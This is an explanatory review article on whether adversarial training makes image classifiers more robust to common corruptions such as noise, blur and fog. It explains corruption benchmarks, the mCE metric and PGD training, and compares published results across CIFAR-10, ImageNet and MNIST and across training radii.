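# Does adversarial training make image classifiers more robust to common corruptions, and does the answer depend on architecture?

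## What are common corruptions, what is adversarial training, and why might one help with the other?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled photographs. Developers mostly test these networks on other photographs from the same collection, and the networks do well on them. Accuracy drops, often steeply, when the test pictures are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Researchers call these degradations common corruptions. Nobody designs them to mislead the network, and some are common in outdoor photographs.

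Networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are images with a small change that an attacker has computed to make the network answer wrongly. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial training is the main defence. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the most damaging small change to an image, and the network then learns from the altered image. The method does not use fog, blur or any other corruption. But adversarial changes and corruptions both alter the pixels and usually leave the object recognisable, so adversarial training might also make a network more robust to corruptions.

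### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test sets that most of this research uses. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which are photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10-C starts from the test images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories. A program applies 15 types of corruption, which fall into four groups, to every image at five levels of severity. This produces 75 damaged copies of each test set.

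| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | a lens out of focus, a glass panel, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | poor lighting, local stretching, low resolution, lossy compression |

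A corruption may be barely visible at the lowest severity and can hide the object at the highest. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied corruptions within a severity level when possible, so each fog image has its own fog pattern.

Under the benchmark's rule, networks should not be trained on the corruptions used to test them. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur did not make it robust to other kinds, so a network trained on the test corruptions would get a score that overstates how well it handles new ones. Training can still include ordinary cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

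In practice, training data isn't always kept separate from the test corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise clearly breaks the separation, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and it probably helps with the other noise types too. Some popular augmentation methods include operations that only resemble a test corruption. Adversarial training has an advantage here because its perturbations come from the network's own errors, not from a list of corruptions. However, the test corruptions can still influence training through the choice of perturbation size. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, chose that size by accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, then checked that using the four extra corruptions would have led to the same results.

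### Corruption accuracy and mean corruption error

Two summary scores are in wide use, and readers easily confuse them. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Corruption accuracy is the plain average over all 75 conditions, turned from an error into an accuracy:

$$\text{corruption accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}.$$

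Mean corruption error, or mCE, first divides the error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick, and only then takes the average:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how difficult each corruption is. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and without the adjustment the harder corruptions would dominate the average. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

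It is tempting to read 1 minus mCE as an accuracy. An example with invented numbers and only two corruptions shows why that fails.

| Invented figures | Error on fog | Error on brightness | Corruption accuracy | mCE | 1 minus mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Network A | 60% | 20% | 60% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Network B | 48% | 30% | 61% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

Network A classifies 60% of the corrupted images correctly, but its 1 minus mCE is 37.5%. The two measures also rank the networks differently. B has the higher corruption accuracy but the worse mCE, because A does so well on brightness, where AlexNet makes few errors and each percentage point therefore counts for more. Unlike accuracy, 1 minus mCE can also be negative. It is −4.4% for SqueezeNet, a compact network in the original benchmark with an mCE of 104.4%.

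CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet, so mCE is not well defined there. For that reason, Kireev and colleagues use average accuracy on both of their datasets. On ImageNet-C, mCE remains the usual score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, supplement it with a curve of accuracy against severity, which shows how severe corruptions must be before a network fails.

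Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate in the formula with its increase over the clean error rate. The two scores can differ sharply. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rises slightly more from clean images to corrupted ones. A low relative mCE doesn't by itself make a network good. Kireev and colleagues point out that a network that gives the same answer to every image has a perfect relative mCE of zero.

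### Adversarial training

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on average, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer for image $x$ gets further from the true label $y$. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside that average:

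$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to attack the network by finding the change $\delta$, within an allowed set $S$, that increases its loss the most. The outer problem is to train the weights so that the loss stays low even under this worst change.

The changes an attacker can make depend on $S$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of radius $\varepsilon$ lets each pixel value change independently by at most $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, at $\varepsilon$. Researchers tend to state $\ell_\infty$ radii in steps of the 0–255 brightness scale, so 8/255 means eight steps, and $\ell_2$ radii for pixel values between 0 and 1. The sizes of the two kinds of radius are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image consists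 of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 lets one value change by about 25 brightness steps, or all of them by less than half a step each. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets all of them change by eight steps at once, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7.

No formula gives the worst $\delta$ for a deep network, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD works as follows.

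1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. Project back: where a value has gone beyond the radius, return it to the edge, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
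5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the resulting image as in ordinary training.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the radius is 8, the search may start at 103, move to 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the limit, so the projection returns it to 108. For an $\ell_2$ limit, each step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it is longer than the radius.

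Such a search could get stuck on a perturbation that raises the loss much less than the worst one would. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, and the losses it reached were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

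On CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 8/255 with seven steps of size 2/255. After adversarial training, their wide ResNet correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images perturbed by a 20-step attack. After ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. This loss of clean accuracy also matters for corruptions, because a network that misclassifies a clean image will seldom classify a foggy version of it correctly.

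Taking seven search steps for every update makes training several times slower. A faster variant, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. It can fail at large radii, because the network may learn to resist that single step but remain vulnerable to PGD. At small radii it works about as well as the longer search, and Kireev and colleagues used it for most of their experiments, with roughly twice the computation of ordinary training.

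### Fully adversarial and mixed training

In the objective above, every training image is an adversarial one. This is fully adversarial training. Mixed adversarial training keeps the clean images and adds the adversarial versions to them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The mixed form is the older of the two. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, replaced some images in each batch with adversarial versions, and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tried the pure min-max objective, then returned to a mixture, and reported that the mixture helps maintain accuracy on clean images.

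Fully adversarial training is meant to make a network resist attacks, even if performance elsewhere suffers. Mixed training can use adversarial images as augmentation, or extra training data meant to improve the network in general, which was the aim of Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. When they trained EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, on adversarial images alone, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 78.2%, against 81.7% with ordinary training. In earlier studies, simple mixing had also generally left clean accuracy below that of ordinary training. The choice between full and mixed training seems to matter less at small perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images from 25% to 100% and found no benefit in keeping clean ones.

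### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, applying the same weights at every position. Each output of a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of that layer's input, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. ResNet, the standard example, is distinguished by shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block, which makes very deep networks trainable.

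The vision transformer (ViT) uses attention instead of sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In attention, the network computes how much weight each patch should give to each of the others, then combines their contents accordingly, so opposite corners of the image can interact in the first layer. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to local windows, shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders, and merges patches as it goes deeper. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with larger filters and many design choices borrowed from transformers, so it helps check whether a difference between ResNet and ViT comes from attention.

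So "local" and "global" are matters of degree, and patch size affects where a model falls between them. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) reduced the patch size of the transformer PVTv2 from four pixels to one on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 76.0% to 87.5%, almost as high as ResNet's.

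The networks also differ in how they rescale their internal signals. ResNet uses batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation computed across each training batch; at test time it uses stored averages. Xie and colleagues argue that this is why simple mixing gives disappointing results, because clean and adversarial images have different statistics and an average over both describes neither properly. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. A comparison of ResNet with ViT under mixed training therefore reflects the difference in normalisation as well as the difference between filters and attention.

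### Why a benefit is not obvious

Corruptions change an image far more than the perturbations used in adversarial training do. Kireev and colleagues found that the $\ell_2$ distance between clean and corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C is about ten times their best training radius of 0.1. Resistance to attacks does not extend much beyond the training radius, and the min-max objective gives no guarantee for images ten times as far away.

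Distance is a poor measure of harm, though. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the 3,072 values has a length of about 5.5, but that length is spread over all directions. Along any one fixed direction, including the one where the network is most fragile, the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.1, the same distance the adversary moved it. Training that moves errors farther away in the worst direction could therefore also help against much longer random changes. This argument is most convincing for noise. It gives much less reason to expect a gain on fog or loss of contrast, which alter an image in an organised way.

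Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, which can offset any gain on corrupted ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 8/255.

| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 81.2% | 14.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 87.9% | 79.2% | 8.7 points |

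The adversarially trained network is worse on corrupted images by two points. Its gap between clean and corrupted images has nevertheless shrunk by more than a third, because clean accuracy fell by nearly eight points. (The original table labels the corruption figures "1-mCE". They are very probably plain accuracies, given that CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet baseline and that 81.2% lies within the range Kireev and colleagues found for a smaller ResNet, from 74.6% with ordinary training to 86.6% with strong augmentation.)

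The ordinary network is the better choice here for a camera that must work in bad weather. The adversarially trained network's narrower gap between clean and corruption accuracy is only weak evidence that its decisions depend less on the details that corruption destroys, because its clean accuracy has fallen so far. A network that guesses at random among the ten categories has no gap. Any claim that adversarial training "improves robustness" to corruptions should therefore be accompanied by both the corruption accuracy and the gap, wherever a study supplies them.

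## Why did the first studies of convolutional networks disagree?

Studies published in 2019 and 2020 disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that an adversarial defence made a network's predictions steadier under noise, blur and weather effects. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reported that adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. But Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found large drops in accuracy on ImageNet-C and wrote that the literature had reached no agreement. The networks in all three studies were convolutional.

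These groups disagreed mainly about how far a result from one dataset applies to another. Their conclusions conflict more than their results do, since no two groups found opposite effects on the same test set. Two of them tested Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier, and both found that adversarial training had made it worse on most corruptions.

### Logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a publicly available ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer categories. The network's developers had fine-tuned it with adversarial logit pairing. This method adds a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the network's raw category scores for a clean image and for its adversarial version.

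Rusak and colleagues cite the result as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, but the figures in the original paper are for Tiny ImageNet-P. This test uses short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or getting brighter, and measures how often the network's answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that logit pairing cut the average probability that the answer changed by 41% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 10% to 5.9%. It also reduced the reshuffling of the network's five most likely categories by 40%.

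These scores don't depend on the true label. A network that labels every frame of a sequence "toucan" is perfectly stable, whatever the picture shows. Another experiment in the same paper shows that a network can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Stability training penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and noisy images, much as logit pairing does for clean and adversarial ones. It made a ResNet-50 slightly more stable, but the mCE was worse than the ordinary network's at every setting Hendrycks and Dietterich tried. They don't report corruption accuracy for logit pairing, so their paper doesn't show whether it helped or hurt on corrupted images.

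Logit pairing is also a poor proxy for adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had bypassed the defence in 2018, as Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a method with little resistance to strong attacks can still make a network more stable under mild everyday changes, but this is only weak evidence of how real adversarial robustness affects corruption accuracy.

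### A gain on CIFAR-10 and a loss on handwritten digits

Ford and colleagues argued on geometric grounds that adversarial examples and errors in random noise have a common origin, and they expected training against one to help with the other. For CIFAR-10, they used the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, including the wide ResNet trained with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 76.3% with ordinary training and 80.9% with adversarial training. The average covers the 15 standard corruptions, except that speckle noise replaces Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur replaces frost.

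Most of the gain comes from noise. If we average their figures by group, accuracy rises from 58.5% to 77.8% on the three noise types, but only from 80.7% to 81.8% on the other twelve corruptions. That smaller rise comes entirely from frosted-glass blur, since average accuracy on the remaining eleven falls from 83.4% to 81.9%.

The same group also tested Mądry and colleagues' network for MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. Adversarial training mostly did harm there.

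| MNIST test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case. Nearly every pixel in a digit image is either black or white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to the nearer extreme. Earlier work had found signs that this adversarially trained network does so. Rounding removes any small change, which is all that an $\ell_\infty$ adversary may make, but it can't undo pepper noise, which changes pixels completely. Rounding is much less useful for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because photographs have many intermediate shades.

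Ford and colleagues did not test adversarial training on ImageNet. They write that no openly released ImageNet network was robust enough at the time to be worth testing.

### Losses on ImageNet

By 2020 such networks existed, and Rusak and colleagues obtained three: a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet from two studies by Shafahi and colleagues, and a ResNet-152 from a study of feature denoising by Xie, Wu and colleagues. Rusak and colleagues compared each with an ordinarily trained network of the same type.

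Unlike the other networks, the AlexNet was trained with universal adversarial training. This method searches for a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify as many images as possible, and trains against that one instead of a new one for each image.

The table compares these results with those of Ford and colleagues. Each cell gives the accuracy after ordinary training, then the accuracy after adversarial training. The noise averages and the CIFAR-10-C figure without noise are calculated from the published accuracies on individual corruptions.

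| Network and test set | All corruptions | Without noise | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 76.3% → 80.9% | 80.7% → 81.8% | 58.5% → 77.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 39.2% → 29.1% | 42.3% → 32.0% | 26.7% → 17.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | 45.0% → 35.0% | 47.9% → 35.9% | 33.2% → 31.5% |
| AlexNet (universal), ImageNet-C | 21.1% → 22.2% | 23.9% → 23.1% | 9.9% → 18.5% |

Both ResNets lose about ten points overall, with the steepest drops on fog and contrast. The ResNet-50 result is more surprising because the network also loses nine points on noise, where the case for a benefit is strongest. AlexNet gains 1.1 points overall because its accuracy on noise almost doubles, while its accuracy on everything else falls slightly. Rusak and colleagues point out that 22.2% is still a very low accuracy.

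They then tested three adversarially robust networks on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits that includes some corruptions not found in ImageNet-C, such as shearing and zigzag lines. Each robust network was less accurate than an ordinary network with the same architecture. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 75.6%, compared with 86.9% for its ordinary counterpart. A network by Wong and colleagues, whose training gives provable guarantees against small attacks, scored 68.6%, compared with 74.3%. The difference was smallest for a network that Rony and colleagues had trained against an $\ell_2$ adversary, which scored 87.0%, compared with 89.8%.

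Mądry and colleagues' network did particularly badly on impulse noise (96% to 55%) and brightness (88% to 27%). Both losses fit the rounding explanation, since impulse noise flips pixels to an extreme and brightening can push a dark background past the point where it rounds to white. The $\ell_2$-trained network lost nothing on impulse noise, so the type of adversary may matter here too.

Rusak and colleagues concluded that robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply robustness to common corruptions. They developed an alternative called adversarial noise training, in which the adversary controls the distribution of random noise rather than the exact change to each image.

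### Worst-case distortions and average corruptions

A fourth study seemed to support the view that adversarial training helps. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 of the ImageNet categories against several kinds of adversary. Some could change pixel values within a limit, and others could warp the image elastically or add JPEG artefacts. Rusak and colleagues summarise the study as finding that adversarial training made the networks more robust to elastic and JPEG changes, which contradicts the losses on full ImageNet.

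Their own figures show a milder conflict. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-152's accuracy on elastic distortion (51.1% to 47.2%) and JPEG compression (60.5% to 58.0%). But it barely changed the ResNet-50's accuracy on elastic distortion (45.2% to 45.4%) and raised it on JPEG compression (53.4% to 56.3%).

The two studies also measured different things. In ImageNet-C, a program draws the warp at random. In the tests of Kang and colleagues, an adversary picks the warp that does the most damage to the network under test. For a set $C$ of possible distortions, the two measures are

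$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\mathbf{1}[f(c(x))=y], \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{c\in C}\,\mathbf{1}[f(c(x))=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Adversarial training can raise worst-case accuracy while lowering average accuracy. Suppose there are 100 ways to warp an image, and an ordinary network misclassifies every image under five of them and none under the other 95. It scores 95% on random warps and 0% against an adversary, who always finds one of the five. Adversarial training then produces a network that classifies 70% of the images correctly under every warp and the other 30% under none. It scores 70% on both tests, so training has raised worst-case accuracy by 70 points and lowered average accuracy by 25. These numbers are invented, but a network that loses clean accuracy in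 becoming more consistent moves in this direction. It can therefore improve against adversarial warps and still do worse on ImageNet-C.

### Which causes can be told apart?

The loss of clean accuracy is an obvious possible explanation. We can roughly estimate how much it could explain by assuming that corruption accuracy falls in the same proportion as clean accuracy and comparing that prediction with the measured value.

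| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy, ordinary | Predicted after adversarial training | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 99.1% → 98.5% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.2% → 87.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.2% → 60.5% | 39.2% | 31.5% | 29.1% |

On ImageNet, the lower clean accuracy could account for roughly three quarters of the ten-point drop. On MNIST it explains almost none of the drop, so adversarial training must have damaged that network in some other way. On CIFAR-10 the network scores eleven points higher than the proportional rule predicts. The rule is crude, but no plausible version of it would reconcile the results from the three datasets.

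The measured gain from adversarial training also depends partly on how good the ordinary network is. In Liu, Tang and colleagues' comparison, which used the same dataset and radius, adversarial training lowered corruption accuracy by two points. Their adversarially trained network is within two points of the one that Ford and colleagues tested, but the ordinary networks are five points apart, enough to turn a gain into a loss. This comparison is approximate because the architectures and the lists of corruptions differ somewhat.

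It is much harder to say why results were worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because too many things changed at once. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while CIFAR-10 has ten. The networks also differ, and different people trained them. The ResNet-152 has a denoising component that its ordinary counterpart lacks, so even comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Image size may be part of the reason. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of the benchmark paper, warns in one sentence, without numbers, that results on 32-by-32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. The same $\ell_\infty$ radius also permits a larger $\ell_2$ change on a larger image. At a radius of 8/255, the maximum $\ell_2$ length is about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12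 on an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. The shift that random noise causes along any one fixed direction does not grow with image size, so the same $\ell_\infty$ radius requires far more resistance, relative to noise, on larger images.

File format is another difference. The released ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so they have some compression on top of each corruption, whereas the CIFAR-10-C files are uncompressed. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, with Gaussian noise. On the most severe Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of images correctly when a program added the noise directly, but 10% when the images came from the released files. Rusak and colleagues used the released files, and neither group tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network on both kinds of images.

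The perturbation radius is perhaps the most important cause that these studies leave open. Both groups used ready-made networks, whose developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks, not to improve corruption accuracy. Rusak and colleagues do not state the radii for ImageNet, but they attacked the ResNet-50 with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel value, about a quarter of one brightness step. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 60.5% to 58.5%, while the ordinary network's fell from 75.2% to 18.1%. The small loss suggests that the developers had trained against much larger changes, and that this had lowered clean accuracy.

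The strength of the noise used in training can make a large difference to corruption accuracy. Ford and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with Gaussian noise, choosing its standard deviation for each image at random up to a maximum. With a maximum of 0.1, corruption accuracy was 81.2%, slightly above that of the adversarially trained network. With a maximum of 0.4, it was 74.7%, below that of ordinary training. Neither group varied the adversarial radius in the same way, so the losses on ImageNet could come from adversarial training itself or from using too large a radius.

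## Does a smaller training perturbation change the answer?

Using a smaller perturbation does change the answer on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues trained one kind of network at a range of perturbation radii and found that a small radius raised accuracy on corrupted images by more than eight points, while the usual radius of 8/255 lowered it slightly. On larger photographs, the best radius raised accuracy by less than one point.

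### One network at many radii

Kireev and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet that normalises before each convolution instead of after it. They used fully adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and repeated it over a grid of radii for both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ limit.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Corruption accuracy | Change |
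|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 1/255 | 82.7% | +8.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 73.8% | −0.8 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.1 | 83.4% | +8.8 |

The two successful adversaries use perturbations of similar size. A perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.22 on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 for a radius of 8/255. The $\ell_2$ adversary did slightly better, but a difference of 0.7 points between single training runs is weak evidence that the choice of norm matters.

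Studies disagree about the effect of training at 8/255. Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, while Liu, Tang and colleagues found a loss of two points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports 79.2% for a public ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, higher than any ordinary CIFAR-10 network in that comparison. Because training recipes vary so much, one group's sweep over several radii is much better evidence about the effect of radius than a comparison across papers.

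At large radii, Kireev and colleagues switched from the single-step attack to a longer search. This matters because a fast method can fail without the failure showing in clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, reports that a fast method called MultiGrad reached 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack when trained and tested at 4/255. At 16/255, it still classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. If a sweep used a single step at every radius, readers could mistake such a collapse for an effect of the radius.

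### A second sweep

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used a multi-step attack to train a ResNet-18 at $\ell_\infty$ radii from 1/255 to 12/255, in steps of 1/255. They also trained a larger network, the wide ResNet-28-10 that Kireev and colleagues also tested, at radii from 2/255 to 12/255, in steps of 2/255. Their published averages cover 19 corruptions, the standard 15 plus the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning. The table below averages the figures for only the standard 15, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded values.

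| $\ell_\infty$ radius | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | Gap | Wide ResNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 85.6% | 65.0% | 20.6 | 57.2% |
| 1/255 | 92.3% | 81.0% | 11.2 | not trained |
| 2/255 | 91.8% | 81.2% | 10.6 | 83.2% |
| 4/255 | 89.1% | 79.3% | 9.8 | 81.6% |
| 8/255 | 83.6% | 74.5% | 9.1 | 75.6% |
| 12/255 | 76.5% | 68.5% | 8.0 | 67.5% |

The two sweeps agree well. In both, the best radius is far below 8/255, and at 8/255 the two small ResNets score within a point of each other (74.5% and 73.8%). The best radius in this sweep is 2/255 rather than 1/255, but the difference between them is only 0.2 points. The larger network's score also declines as the radius increases beyond 2/255.

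The gains of 16 points for the ResNet-18 and 26 for the wide one are much larger than the eight points in the earlier sweep, but they are measured against unusually poor ordinary networks. These classify only about 85.5% of clean images correctly, when 95% is normal for CIFAR-10. Sridhar and colleagues trained them for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and the adversarial networks for 200. Their schedule first lowers the learning rate at epoch 75, so the ordinary networks never reached the stage at which accuracy usually rises most. If we use the 74.6% of Kireev and colleagues as the baseline instead, the ResNet-18 gains about seven points at 2/255 and nothing at 8/255.

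The paper also contains two conflicting sets of clean accuracies. In one, clean accuracy hardly depends on the radius, with the ResNet-18 scoring 88.3% at 1/255 and 83.5% at 12/255. In the other, which the table uses, it falls much more steeply. The flatter set is hard to believe, since it would make the network trained at 1/255 more accurate on artificially brightened images (90.6%) than on clean ones. *SORA* also reports a steep fall in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 87.9% at 4/255 to 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports a slight but consistent drop between 4/255 and 8/255 on medical images.

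### Why accuracy peaks at a small radius

Corruption accuracy is clean accuracy minus the gap between the two. For a training radius $\varepsilon$,

$$A_{\text{corr}}(\varepsilon) = A_{\text{clean}}(\varepsilon) - G(\varepsilon).$$

A larger radius lowers both clean accuracy and the gap $G$. Accuracy on corrupted images rises as long as $G$ shrinks faster than clean accuracy falls, and it peaks where the two rates are equal.

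That point comes very early in the second sweep. Raising the training perturbation from 1/255 to 2/255 lowers the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by half a point and narrows the gap by slightly more. Raising it from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by eight points but narrows the gap by only 1.5, so the added adversarial robustness helps little against corruptions.

A standard approximation helps explain why the first small step does most of the work. When the radius is small, the loss is nearly linear around each image, and the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation raises it by the radius times the length of its gradient:

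$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2.$$

Adversarial training at a small radius therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. Ordinary networks have very large gradients, so even a light penalty shrinks them a great deal and leaves less for a heavier penalty to remove. Attack results are consistent with this. The ordinary ResNet-18 of Sridhar and colleagues classifies 18% of images correctly under an attack of 2/255. Training at 1/255 raises that to 72%, and doubling the training radius adds only six more points.

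Sridhar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that corruptions switch fewer units on or off in networks trained at smaller radii. Many units pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, so a corruption that pushes an input across zero changes what the unit passes on. They found that inputs to the final units lie further from zero, on average, in networks trained at smaller radii. This could be part of the mechanism, but they did not test whether moving the inputs away from zero raises accuracy, and an average doesn't show how many inputs lie close to zero. The fall in clean accuracy already accounts for most of the decline at larger radii, and they gave it little weight because they took clean accuracy to be roughly constant.

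For resistance to attacks, the best radius is much larger. The same ResNet-18 did best against attacks of 2/255 when trained at 4/255, and best against attacks of 4/255 when trained at 8/255. Sridhar and colleagues recommend training somewhat above the strength of the expected attack. A network tuned for corruptions gives up most of this protection:

| Training radius of the ResNet-18 | Corrupted images | Images under an 8/255 attack |
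|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.2% | 19.4% |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 48.8% |

So the networks that gain most on corruptions are not the ones people usually call adversarially robust. A released network chosen for its resistance to strong attacks was probably trained with too large a perturbation radius for fog and noise.

### Did the choice of radius inflate the result?

Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius on the test corruptions. This gave adversarial training an advantage over ordinary training, which has no radius to tune. The results did not change when they checked them with the four tuning corruptions.

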